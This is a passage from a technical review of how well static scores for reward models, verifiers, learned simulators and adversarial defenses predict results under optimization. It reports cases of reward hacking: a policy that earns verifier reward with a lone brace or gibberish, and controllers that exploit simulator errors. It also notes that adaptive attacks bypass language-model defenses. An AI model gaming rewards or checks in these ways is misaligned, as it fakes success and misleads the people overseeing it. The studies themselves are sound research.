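The training experiment is better evidence for fidelity. Lai and colleagues trained one version of each Qwen model to give correct verdicts and another to give correct verdicts with matching reasons. At 8 billion parameters, the two versions were within 0.6 points of each other in accuracy on every benchmark. The policy trained with the verdict-only version as its reward model averaged 57.6, compared with 59.7 for the version also rewarded for its reasons and 58.1 for the original Qwen3-8B. At 14 billion parameters, the averages were 59.4 with the verdict-only version, 61.7 with the version also rewarded for its reasons, and 59.1 with the original model. The differences are small and each average comes from one reported policy, but the version rewarded for its reasons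 produced the highest-scoring policy at both sizes.

Fidelity has a circularity problem, however, because the same model, Gemini-3-Pro, wrote the reference explanations and judged whether other explanations matched them. For two of the three benchmarks, Gemini-3-Pro was given only the correct label and had to infer why that response was better. For the third, HelpSteer3, it merged comments from human reviewers into a single explanation. When Gemini-3-Pro was tested as a reward model, its spurious correctness was the lowest, at 1.6% to 5.6%. Good reasoning may explain this, but the model was also being compared with its own explanations.

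Human annotators checked 53 of its judgments on HelpSteer3 and largely agreed (an F1 score of 0.90), but they did not check the explanations written from labels alone. The reward models trained for matching reasons also learned from Gemini-3-Pro's explanations, so their policies may have improved because the reward models learned from a stronger model, regardless of what fidelity measures.

### Less accurate reward models with better policies

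A benchmark can also fail by measuring the wrong thing. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built 2,830 pairs in which both responses are good by general standards but only one meets a particular user's needs. They used six reward models for best-of-16 sampling and for PPO, with a 0.5-billion-parameter policy and no KL penalty. Another language model judged the results against each user's listed needs.

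Ma and colleagues call accuracy on their benchmark a faithful predictor of how a reward model will steer a policy. Across six reward models, the rank correlation between accuracy and downstream performance was 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO. Both correlations were higher than those for two earlier personalized benchmarks, but with only six models, about a quarter of random orderings would give a correlation of at least 0.37, and statistical significance would require about 0.89.

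InternLM2-7B was the most accurate of the six reward models and produced the best policy under both methods. InternLM2-1.8B was by far the least accurate, at about 54%, yet it came second under both. InternLM2-20B got about 66% of pairs right and came last under both. PPO with InternLM2-20B lowered the policy's average score from 0.14 to 0.08.

Best-of-16 and PPO ranked the six reward models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.94. In this experiment, best-of-16, the lighter of the two closed-loop tests, predicted the PPO ranking much better than accuracy did. It needs outputs from the policy and a trusted judge, but no training run.

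In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) claimed that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than highly accurate ones. They saved reward models at many stages of training and used them to train small language models to answer questions with PPO. The reward models' accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. For each criterion, the best policy came from a reward model in the middle of the range.

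The evidence for this paradox is weak. If accuracy had only a slight effect, the most accurate of many saved reward models would still rarely produce the best policy, because results vary by chance between runs. The reward models that judged the policies were themselves only 70% to 78% accurate, barely better than the best ones under test. Chen and colleagues suggest that policies overfit to very accurate reward models. They also report that the most successful reward models gave more varied rewards for relevance and completeness, which fits Razin and colleagues' theory of reward variance, but less varied rewards for factuality, which does not.

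### Accurate verifiers that policies exploit

Mathematics offers a cleaner test because the true objective is easier to check. Instead of a reward model, developers often use a *verifier*, a program or language model that decides whether a policy's final answer matches a known correct one. Its static score consists of *precision*, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and *recall*, the share of correct answers that it accepts.

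Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that verifiers with hand-written rules had a precision of about 99% or more on mathematics, but rejected many correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as 45° instead of π/4. The researchers therefore had a language model recheck every answer that the rules rejected. They also fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier to do this, which raised its precision on the rejected answers from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%.

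They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy. For about 450 iterations, the reward from the fine-tuned verifier stayed close to the reward GPT-4o gave the same answers. The verifier's reward then rose sharply, while GPT-4o's fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish, which the verifier accepted as correct.

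The same verifier failed on another set of mathematics problems and on general science questions. The table shows the best result from each run:

| Second opinion after the rules | DeepscaleR (mathematics) | Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | WebInstruct-Verified (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Policy before training* | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| None | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Fine-tuned verifier | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |
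| general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |

Another team's model, general-verifier, also has 1.5 billion parameters and was also trained specifically for the task. It was more accurate than the fine-tuned verifier, with a precision of 90% and a recall of 86% on the answers the rules rejected, and no policy exploited it in these runs. High accuracy therefore does not make a verifier exploitable. The static test contained only ordinary attempts at mathematics problems, so it did not measure how a verifier would treat a lone brace.

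Huang and colleagues tested verifiers with 13 kinds of deceptive wrong answers to 471 problems. The fine-tuned verifier accepted 30% of the answers made of empty symbols, up from 24% before fine-tuning, and 35% of those with a misleading opening phrase, up from 22%. xVerify-3B, which gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning, accepted about 1% or less of each main kind of deceptive answer. During training, the reward it assigned stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's.

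This probe correctly identified one vulnerable and one robust verifier, but it also raised false alarms. The verifier that had not been fine-tuned accepted nearly a quarter of the empty-symbol answers, and general-verifier accepted 29% of wrong answers that came with an explanation, yet the policies trained with them exploited neither verifier. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policies were too weak to find these flaws. If so, a more capable policy may exploit a verifier that a weaker one did not.

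Ordinary accuracy still matters. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares training with a rule-based verifier to training with a strong language model as the verifier. The choice made little difference when the answers were numbers or simple expressions, but a large one when they were complex mathematical objects. The language model's verdicts were correct 95% of the time. When rules reject many correct answers, the policy loses much of its training signal, and a more accurate verifier restores it.

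### Why the correlations disagree

Accuracy predicted the outcome well in Frick and colleagues' experiment and poorly in several others:

| Experiment | Reward models | Learner | Correlation with outcome | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| Lai and colleagues (HelpSteer3) | 7 | PPO | 0.37 | −0.53 to 0.88 |
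| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Best-of-16 | 0.26 (rank) | −0.70 to 0.88 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | PPO | 0.37 (rank) | −0.63 to 0.91 |

One explanation is optimization pressure. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, the reward models scored only responses from the untuned chatbot. DPO then trained on those fixed choices, so no reward model scored the changing policy's responses. A reward-model flaw that shows up in one of every 10,000 responses would affect about 13 of the 128,000 responses, and so at most about 13 of the 8,000 training pairs. Under PPO, however, a policy that comes across the flaw can exploit it more and more often. Frick and colleagues warn that PPO may be more prone to overoptimization and may need different qualities in a reward model.

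The verifier experiment shows this effect most clearly. The verifier, the policy and the problems stayed the same throughout the run, and the verifier's reward was reliable until the policy had trained against it for about 450 iterations. Wen and colleagues' experiment with flipped labels is weaker evidence of the same effect, since accuracy predicted the outcome somewhat better for best-of-n than for PPO. Ma and colleagues' results do not fit the explanation, because accuracy was already a poor predictor under best-of-16.

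The gap between 0.77 and the lower correlations could arise without a difference in optimization pressure, though. The intervals for the small experiments overlap almost entirely. Each result also depends heavily on one or two reward models. The Athene pair raises the correlation in Frick and colleagues' data, and RRM-32B lowers it in Lai and colleagues'.

A narrow range of scores also weakens a correlation. The accuracies of Frick and colleagues' nine reward models on PPE's human preferences have a standard deviation of 3.0 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for Lai and colleagues' seven. If the underlying relationship were the same, the narrower range alone would reduce a correlation of 0.77 to about 0.47. Lai and colleagues found a correlation of 0.22 on that benchmark, which is well within sampling error of 0.47 for seven reward models.

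The studies also measured different outcomes. Frick and colleagues took their static test, most of their training prompts and their final votes from the same website. Lai and colleagues measured reward models' accuracy on human preferences but evaluated the trained policies partly on competition mathematics and programming. A reward model can be good at predicting which chat answer people prefer without helping a policy solve mathematics problems.

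Optimization pressure therefore explains how an accurate component can fail, but these experiments don't show that it explains the difference between their correlations. A direct test would use the same reward models to train the same policy with both DPO and PPO, and have people judge the results. It would also need far more reward models, because reliably distinguishing a correlation of 0.77 from one of 0.37 in separate samples would require about 40 reward models per sample.

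## Learned simulators tested by planning and training in them

A reward model only scores what a learner produces, while a dynamics model also supplies the situations in which the learner acts next. The dynamics model's errors can therefore compound from step to step as the learner searches for errors that raise its score.

### The loop of model-based reinforcement learning

Model-based reinforcement learning repeats four steps:

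1. Fit a dynamics model to the recorded transitions by maximizing the sum of log p(s′ | s, a), where s is the current state, a the action and s′ the next state.
2. Search for actions with high predicted reward, or train a policy on simulated experience.
3. Act in the real environment and record what happens.
4. Add the new records to the data and fit the model again.

Refitting corrects some errors automatically. If the model wrongly predicts a high reward somewhere, the planner goes there, and the next model learns from the low reward it actually receives. This correction stops when real trials are too expensive or dangerous. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* explains that in offline training, developers typically freeze the model after its initial training, so a policy can keep exploiting the same error.

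A planner relies on far more predictions than a test set contains. Lambert and colleagues used PETS, a method that replans before every action. To balance the pole, the planner scored five rounds of 400 action sequences, each 25 steps long, and drew each new round's candidates near the best 40 of the previous one. A 200-step trial therefore involved 400,000 sequences and at least 10 million predicted transitions, while the test set recorded from the planner's own runs had 3,780 transitions. An error that affects one prediction in 100,000 would probably be missing from that test set but occur about 100 times per trial. The search would then favor the sequences in which the error raises the predicted reward.

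### High scores in a simulator without fireballs

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber describe a case of such exploitation in *World Models* (2018). They used a video game level in which monsters shoot fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. They fitted a simulator to 10,000 games of random play and trained a controller entirely inside it. Early controllers learned movements that kept the simulated monsters from shooting or made fireballs vanish as they formed, but these movements don't have that effect in the real game.

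Ha and Schmidhuber then varied the simulator's *temperature*, which sets how random its predictions are, and trained a controller at each setting:

| Temperature | Average score in the simulator | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| *Random play* | – | 210 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers survived almost the whole simulated game but did no better than random play in the real one. Exploitation explains only part of this gap, because at 0.10 the simulated monsters never shot, whatever the controller did, so the simulated game was too easy. Raising the temperature added randomness, which made the simulated game harder and its flaws more difficult to exploit, until the game became too hard to learn from.

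Across the five temperature settings, simulated and real scores have a rank correlation of −0.7. The controller with the highest simulated score had the lowest score in the real game. Finding the best temperature required tests in the real game.

### Likelihood and reward across 3,400 models

Lambert and colleagues, who coined the term *objective mismatch*, made the first systematic study of whether a dynamics model's likelihood predicts the reward of a planner that uses it. They collected 1,000 models of the pole-balancing task (*cartpole*) and 2,400 models of *half-cheetah*, a simulated two-legged runner. For each model, they averaged the planner's reward over 10 trials and computed the likelihood on three kinds of test data:

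- **Expert data** came from runs with nearly the highest possible reward (2,400 transitions for cartpole and 3,000 for half-cheetah).
- **On-policy data** came from the planner's own runs (3,780 and 90,900).
- **Full-space data** covered the possible states and actions evenly (16,807 and 200,000).

On expert data, models with higher likelihood tended to yield more reward, though with wide scatter. The relationship weakened as the test data covered more of the state space, and on full-space data there was no clear trend.

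This result is consistent with the theory, in which a test score is unreliable when the test data poorly cover the states the learner will visit. An even grid consists mostly of states that a good controller never enters, and the models had seen little data from them. Expert data match the visited states better, but they come from a controller that already performs well, which the developer of a new system does not have. The trend on expert data also needs some caution, because the half-cheetah results form two clusters. Some early trials ended in a failure from which the planner could not recover, which separated them from the rest. A correlation across both clusters can arise even if likelihood does not predict performance within either one.

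Likelihood was also a poor guide to when to stop training. The researchers retested cartpole models after every pass through the training data. For the probabilistic models, reward peaked and then declined, while error on held-out data was still slowly falling after 500 passes. The common practice of choosing the version with the lowest held-out error would therefore have selected a model that earned less reward than an earlier version.

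Computing the likelihood on whole trajectories instead of shuffled transitions slightly raised its correlation with reward on cartpole and made the relationship somewhat tighter on half-cheetah. One outlier can dominate a random batch, whereas a planner depends on a connected sequence of predictions.

### The altered last layer

Lambert and colleagues altered a pole-balancing model to cut its reward from 176, close to the maximum of about 180, to 98. The original model was a single probabilistic network from a PETS run, with a log-likelihood of 4.827 on held-out data from the planner's own runs.

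They changed the model's last layer with CMA-ES, an evolutionary search that tries many random variations and moves toward the best ones, so it needs no gradient of the reward. A large penalty steered the search away from variations that reduced the held-out likelihood. Along an expert trajectory, planning with the original and altered models produced similar actions except for a peak at one time step.

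Lambert and colleagues expect a search over all parameters to find worse cases. The scatter among the 3,400 ordinary models is better evidence of how often such models arise without a deliberate search.

The experiment differs from exploitation by a learner because the search altered the model to harm the planner, while a planner leaves the model unchanged and looks for overly favorable predictions. The search had to preserve likelihood only on the planner's own data, so a broader test set might have revealed the change, though it would also have counted many errors that don't matter.

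As a remedy, Lambert and colleagues proposed giving more weight in training to transitions near the best trajectory. This improved control when data were scarce, but models trained only on points very close to that trajectory did worse, because the planner sometimes strayed from it. The method also requires knowing the best trajectory in advance.

### Changing how the learner uses the model

**Ensembles.** PETS trains five networks and averages the planned reward over their predictions. These predictions tend to differ more where data are scarce. The disagreement is a useful diagnostic because a developer can compute it without real outcomes, on the states a policy visits in simulation.

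But the networks can share an error. Suppose each network's estimate of a plan's reward has an error with a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are independent, averaging five estimates reduces this to about 0.45. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging reduces it only to about 0.92, while the spread among the estimates is about 0.45. The disagreement between networks then understates the error of their average by about half. Ensembles of reward models have the same weakness.

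**Short rollouts.** MBPO (model-based policy optimization, 2019) starts each simulated run, or *rollout*, from a recorded state and stops it after a few steps. This greatly limits compounding error, because the simulation lemma's bound grows roughly with the square of the horizon. The matching static test measures error over the same number of steps, starting from states the current policy recently visited. A policy can still exploit an error within a single step. Short rollouts also require a separate estimate of the reward after the rollout ends, which can also be wrong.

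**Pessimism.** MOPO and MOReL, two methods from 2020 for offline training, penalize a policy for entering states where the model may be wrong. MOPO replaces the reward with

r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where u estimates the model's error and λ sets the strength of the penalty. MOReL ends a simulated run with a large penalty when the predictions of an ensemble differ too much. If the penalty always covers the loss that the model's error could cause, the penalized score is a lower limit on the real reward, and a learner can safely maximize it. The useful static measurement is then whether u is large wherever the model is wrong. A model with a higher average error but a better estimate of that error may be the safer one to optimize. Setting the penalty is difficult, because, as *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out, a strict threshold discards useful simulated experience and a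 loose one admits states the model cannot predict.

**Value equivalence.** A model can also learn only what matters for choosing actions. It is value-equivalent if, for every state and action,

E[V(s′)] under the model = E[V(s′)] in the real environment,

where V(s′) is the reward a policy can expect from the next state onward. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* reviews 46 papers and finds that this is the most common of four approaches. DeepMind's MuZero, which plays Go, chess and video games, is the best-known example. Its model predicts rewards, values and the moves that its own search will favor, but not the next board or screen. The likelihood of the next observation is therefore not even defined.

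A developer can test a learned simulator by its error in predicted value, but this error can change as the policy improves. Suppose an action leads to state A and the simulator predicts state B. If the current policy can earn 10 from either state, the value error is zero. If the policy later learns to earn 15 from A but still earns 10 from B, the simulator underestimates the action's value by 5, although neither the simulator nor the environment has changed.

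**Reweighting.** Another approach gives more weight to simulated transitions that are more probable in the real environment than in the simulator. The weights come from a classifier trained to distinguish real from simulated transitions. The classifier's accuracy on the current policy's transitions could also measure the simulator's quality, since no classifier can do better than chance if the simulator is perfect. But the weights multiply over time, so estimates for long runs can be very noisy.

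### Feedback without optimization: driving and fixed policies

Tests of self-driving software show the effect of feedback when no learner is searching for errors. In an *open-loop* test, the planner proposes a path for a recorded traffic scene, and the score is that path's distance from the one the human driver took. The next scene comes from the recording, whatever the planner proposed. In a *closed-loop* test, the planner's steering moves the car, so earlier mistakes affect later scenes.

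Suppose planner A always heads half a degree to the left at 10 meters per second and never corrects its position. After one second it is 9 centimeters off the human's path, which is a small open-loop error. In closed-loop driving, a 1.8-meter-wide car that starts in the middle of a 3.5-meter lane would cross the line after about 10 seconds. Planner B is typically 20 centimeters off, so its open-loop score is worse, but it stays in its lane because it steers back toward the middle.

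Codevilla, López and colleagues showed in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) that networks with the same prediction error could drive very differently. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues got the best open-loop results from a planner that ignored other traffic and used only the lane's center line and the car's own motion. In closed-loop tests, it drove worse than a simple rule-based planner with poor open-loop scores. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes the same problem between parts of a vehicle's software. Developers usually build the trajectory-forecasting and control modules separately, and modules that pass their own tests may fail when combined.

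Robotics researchers isolate feedback in a similar way by running finished policies inside a learned simulator and comparing the simulated success rates with real ones. Many of these simulators are *video world models*, which generate the camera images that would follow from a robot's actions. In *ProWorld* (2026), simulated and real success had a correlation of 0.95 across 12 policy-task combinations, compared with 0.67 and 0.33 for two other simulators. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 across policies with widely different success rates, based on 20 real and 50 simulated attempts per policy.

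Simulated and real success rates can correlate highly despite a systematic bias. In one version of *ProWorld*'s simulator, the fitted line gives a simulated success rate of 18% for a policy that always fails in reality. Adding recordings of failures to the training data reduced this to 11%. For a policy that always succeeds, the rate is 94% without those recordings and 93% with them. The simulator overestimates the worst policies most. A learner choosing among many weak candidates would favor those whose failures the simulator doesn't reproduce.

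Such a correlation also depends on the policies and tasks in the comparison. *WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used five versions of one policy to test Ctrl-World, the simulator with a correlation of 0.33 in the *ProWorld* comparison. Ctrl-World's results correlated strongly with those of a conventional physics simulator, though it again overestimated success. None of these experiments trained the policies in the simulator being tested, so they measure its accuracy under feedback but not under optimization pressure.

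### Visual quality, controllability and task success

Developers have often judged video world models by how realistic their videos look, but *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much each model helped an agent complete tasks. The agent proposed several plans, the model generated the expected views for each, and the agent carried out the plan with the best predicted result before planning again. The tasks included identifying a partly hidden object (551 episodes) and finding the place where a photograph was taken (144 episodes).

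| Simulator | Objects identified | Places found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 35.4% |
| SVD (1.5 billion parameters) | 57.7% | 40.3% |
| SVD, further trained on actions and views | 61.0% | 43.1% |
| Wan2.1 (14 billion) | 58.3% | 38.2% |
| Wan2.1, further trained on actions and views | 62.6% | 45.1% |

Further training on which views follow which actions helped more than a nearly tenfold increase in model size. Task success rose with *controllability*, which Zhang and colleagues measured as the similarity between the predicted views and those that actually followed the same actions. A visual appeal score from two models trained to match human preferences did not reliably indicate success.

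Controllability is itself a static metric, so the experiment favors a static test of the effect of actions over one of general appearance. A closed-loop result on one task was also a good predictor of the result on another. Across the 16 simulators that the researchers tested on both tasks with the same agent, the published success rates on the two tasks have a correlation of 0.86, although some of these simulators are versions of one another.

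Identification with the further-trained SVD also rose, from 53.4% to 61.0%, when the average number of simulated plans per episode increased from 3 to 11. This is very light optimization compared with PETS, which scored 2,000 action sequences before each action, so it doesn't show that heavier search would be safe. When a robot arm had to handle objects, the best simulator raised success only from 44.5% to 46.5%, or four more successes in 200 attempts.

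In *WorldArena*, Shang and colleagues averaged 16 measures of video quality into one score for each of 14 models. This score had a correlation of 0.825 with human ratings of the videos, 0.600 with the success of policies trained on the generated data, and 0.360 with success when the model itself planned the robot's actions. It makes sense that the correlation falls as the test moves from appearance to usefulness, but the researchers tested only six models on the two robot tasks. With six models, a correlation of 0.360 has a 95% interval of about −0.64 to 0.91, so the evidence is too weak to rank the three relationships with confidence.

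Individual scores reveal differences that an average hides. Google's video generator Veo 3.1 scored 0.66 for image quality and 0.12 for the accuracy of the robot arm's path, while Ctrl-World scored 0.35 and 0.48 on the same measures.

### Training policies inside video world models

Training a policy in a simulator is a harder test of the simulator than choosing among a few plans, because the policy keeps changing in response to the simulator's rewards. In *WorldArena 2.0*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the same initial robot policy in seven learned simulators, then tested the resulting policies in RoboTwin 2.0, a conventional physics simulator that served as the true environment. The percentages in brackets give each gain as a share of the gain from training in RoboTwin, the same kind of ratio that Wen and colleagues used for reward models.

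| Training environment | Success at clicking a bell | Success at adjusting a bottle |
|---|---|---|
| *None (initial policy)* | 43.8% | 55.1% |
| iVideoGPT | 52.5% (20%) | 56.3% (5%) |
| IRASim | 53.1% (22%) | 61.3% (26%) |
| OpenSora | 56.3% (29%) | 60.2% (21%) |
| Cosmos-Predict 2.5 | 67.4% (54%) | 63.5% (35%) |
| RoboScape | 68.8% (57%) | 60.7% (24%) |
| Ctrl-World | 69.5% (59%) | 70.7% (66%) |
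| WoVR | 75.0% (72%) | 67.2% (51%) |
| *RoboTwin 2.0* | 87.3% | 78.9% |

These policies learned from a reward model trained on simulator data. Jin and colleagues also tried two other kinds of reward, and all 42 runs improved on the initial policy, so imperfect simulators can be useful for training. But they report the best checkpoint of each run, chosen on the same episodes used for the final score, and they trained with only one random seed. As in Malik and colleagues' PPO experiment, reporting the best checkpoint hides any later collapse. The shortfall relative to training in RoboTwin also has two causes, since the RoboTwin run used the true reward as well as the true physics.

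The study publishes video-quality scores for only three of the seven simulators, which is too few to show whether static scores predict the results of training. Of those three, Ctrl-World has the most accurate arm paths and produced the best policies. IRASim has the second most accurate paths but produced worse policies than Cosmos-Predict 2.5.

*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how training in imagination can fail when a simulator shows a robot grasping an object that the same movements would miss in reality, so that the policy learns from a false success. WoVR starts some simulated runs from critical moments, especially those where the current policy fails, which shortens the predictions much as MBPO does. It also refits the simulator once to recordings of the improved policy. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) explains that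 refitting is useful because a fixed simulator fails most often on states that a changed policy visits.

In Jiang and colleagues' main experiment, each method could use 2,500 trajectories per task suite from LIBERO, a standard set of simulated robot tasks. The starting policy had an average success rate of 40.5%. Direct reinforcement learning raised it to 44.6%, WMPO, which trains in a fixed learned simulator, raised it to 50.9%, and WoVR raised it to 69.5%. On one real robot arm, WoVR raised average success over three tasks from 51.1% to 80.0%, while WMPO reached 64.5%.

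A later experiment gives some indication of how much refitting contributed. *HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran WoVR without refitting on three of the four task suites and reported an average of 60.9%, compared with Jiang and colleagues' 80.8% on the same suites. Other differences between the experiments explain part of this gap. WMPO does not refit its simulator in either experiment, and its average also fell, from 63.3% to 56.8%. Refitting probably accounts for much of the rest, but only a comparison under identical settings could confirm that.

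HaWMPO itself is a current form of pessimism. A separate network estimates how unreliable each simulated video segment is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and training uses the reward

(1 − αH) × R,

where H is the estimated unreliability, R the original reward and α the strength of the penalty. Average success rose from 48.7% for the initial policy to 63.7%. The lead over WoVR without refitting is only 2.8 points, and Chen and colleagues chose α separately for each suite according to the success rates it produced. On a real robot, successes rose from 27 to 32 in 40 attempts, which could be due to chance.

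The formula also offers less protection than MOPO's subtraction. On two of the three suites, the best α was 0.3, so a false success keeps at least 70% of its reward, while a failure gets zero. The training algorithm also standardizes rewards within each group of simulated attempts, so the penalty cancels out if all the attempts in a group are equally unreliable.

Most of these experiments use a conventional simulator as the true environment, and success there is a proxy for success on a physical robot. Jin and colleagues tested six models as planners and data generators in the RoboTwin simulator and on a physical robot. The rank correlation between success in the two settings was 0.35, which is compatible with no relationship given so few models. Several models that completed some tasks in simulation had almost no success on the physical robot. In a trial with ten attempts per policy, progress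 through the stages of lifting a real bottle rose from 10% for the initial policy to 25% and 30% for policies trained inside WoVR and Ctrl-World.

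## Adversarial defenses re-tested by attackers who know them

Security researchers can easily repeat the closed-loop evaluation of a published defense for an image classifier. Checking an attack only requires comparing the classifier's answer with the correct label, whereas checking a robot policy requires physical trials. The researchers take the defense as its developers released it and run an adaptive attack, which is designed for that specific defense. Because only the attack has changed, any drop in accuracy comes from the stronger attack.

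### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

*Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly whatever the attacker does within the threat model:

robust accuracy = E [ min over x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε of 1{f(x′) = y} ].

This measure is the counterpart of Carlini and colleagues' worst-case loss and counts a correct label as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Most of the results below are for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and for an attacker who can change each color value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255 (ε = 8/255).

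The minimum is there because an attacker needs only one altered image that works. Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values with up to 17 permitted settings each, which makes about 10³⁷⁸⁰ permitted versions. Nobody can check them all, so an attack searches for one that fools the classifier. If the search fails, the image counts as robust, even if such a version exists. Measured robust accuracy is therefore always at least as high as the true value, as Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) explain in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. Testing more images doesn't reduce the overestimate caused by a weak attack.

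A fair re-test has to stay within the threat model that the defense's developers stated. Carlini and colleagues point out that fooling a classifier with larger changes to its input than the developers allowed may be useful research but does not refute the developers' claim. Carlini and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows everything about the defense except secrets that are easy to replace, such as freshly drawn random numbers. Cryptographers likewise assume that an attacker knows the algorithm but not the key.

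### Four rounds of re-tests

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference. All nine papers argued, without proof, that their methods withstood attackers with full knowledge. Its attacks defeated six of the defenses completely and one partly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) chose thirteen later defenses to illustrate different ideas, and substantially weakened or defeated all of them. Croce and colleagues re-tested nine defenses that adjust the image or the classifier each time they receive an input. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) re-tested one promising defense.

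The table shows some of the results on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of about 8/255. An asterisk marks defenses that their developers combined with *adversarial training*, which trains a classifier on images that an attack alters during training.

| Re-test | Defense | Original robust accuracy | Re-tested | Same model without the defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Thermometer encoding* | 80% | 30% | about 50% |
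| 2018 | PixelDefend | 46% | 9% | – |
| 2020 | k-winners-take-all* | 50% | 0.2% | – |
| 2020 | Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | – |
| 2020 | Mixup inference* | 57% | 44% | 43% |
| 2020 | ME-Net* | 50% | 32% | over 40% |
| 2022 | Stable neural ODE* | 58% | 52% | 54% |
| 2022 | Purification with a generative model | 70% | 34% | 0% |
| 2024 | Ensemble everything everywhere | 62% | 11% | – |

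Seven of the nine defenses from 2018 had what Athalye and colleagues call *obfuscated gradients*. Standard attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the image raises the classifier's loss fastest. A defense can make the gradient useless to these attacks without removing the images that fool the classifier. The gradient may be missing or wrong because the defense contains a step function, it may vary randomly between queries, or it may vanish or explode over a long computation. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each color value with a row of ones and zeros, so a small change has either no effect or a sudden one. The original tests measured how well a defense obstructed gradient-following attacks, but a different search could still find images that fooled the classifier.

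Adding a defense to an adversarially trained classifier sometimes made it less robust. Thermometer encoding cut robust accuracy from about 50% to 30%, and ME-Net also ended up below adversarial training alone. In both cases, the classifier was trained against an attack that the defense obstructed, so it never saw the altered images that a better attack produces.

Tramèr and colleagues report that the share of new defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Most of the thirteen defenses they re-tested had therefore already faced such an attack, though at least three of the papers included no adaptive analysis. The earlier adaptive tests were inadequate because some reused attacks that had beaten a different defense, some stopped the search too early, and some optimized for a goal that didn't match a successful attack. The re-tests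 needed only known techniques. The researchers contacted the developers of every defense, and all but one team acknowledged that the new attacks worked.

One of the thirteen defenses used separate detectors to reject suspicious images. Tramèr and colleagues initially expected it to survive because its evaluation looked sound. But the attack in that evaluation tried to fool all the detectors for wrong classes at once, when fooling one was enough. Correcting this lowered robust accuracy from 30% to 11%.

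In Croce and colleagues' results, the original scores were also poor predictors of which defense was better. Among the eight of nine defenses tested against changes of up to 8/255, the rank correlation between original and re-tested robust accuracy is 0.55, which is compatible with no relationship for so few defenses. The robust accuracy of the underlying classifier, without the defense, has a correlation of 0.96 with the re-tested result. Most of the defenses added little, so the re-tested robustness came mainly from the underlying classifier. Four of the nine reduced robust accuracy, and the slowest took 518 times as long as the plain classifier to label an image.

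"Ensemble everything everywhere" combines predictions from several layers of a network, using noisy copies of the image at different resolutions. It looked more credible than most defenses because attacks on it produced changes that people could recognize, such as cat-like features when the target was "cat". This often happens with truly robust classifiers. The defense also scored 62% under AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks. An adaptive attack by Zhang and colleagues lowered this to 11%, and lowered the score on the harder CIFAR-100 from 48% to 14%. They tested only 100 images, but the drops are too large to be sampling error. They did not test the larger, adversarially trained versions, which the developers had not released.

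Zhang and colleagues' first report was wrong because a bug made the altered images differ from the originals by up to ten times the allowed amount. One of the defense's developers found the mistake. A re-test gives a valid upper bound on a defense's accuracy under attack only if the altered images stay within the allowed limit, so Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the images and checking them with a separate program.

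Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count over thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later work showed to be ineffective. One recent family of defenses cleans, or purifies, the image with a diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), the best-known example scored 70.6% on CIFAR-10 in its original test, but 46.8% and 45.8% in two re-tests. *TARO* (2026) traces the overestimated robustness of another purification defense, CLIPure, to an incomplete gradient in the original test. Researchers have made the same mistake with privacy defenses, which try to stop attackers from reconstructing training data. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that attacks with simple adaptive changes recovered substantially more data than the usual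 fixed attacks. Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve language-model defenses in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) and found that stronger adaptive attacks could bypass them.

AI agents can now carry out some adaptive attacks, which Tramèr and colleagues had concluded could not be automated. In the published version of *AutoAdvExBench*, an ensemble of agents broke 37% of real-world defenses and 87% of simplified versions written as exercises. The agents used models such as Claude Opus 4, so newer models could probably break more. If re-testing becomes routine, developers will be able to run it before publication.

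### Where image robustness stands

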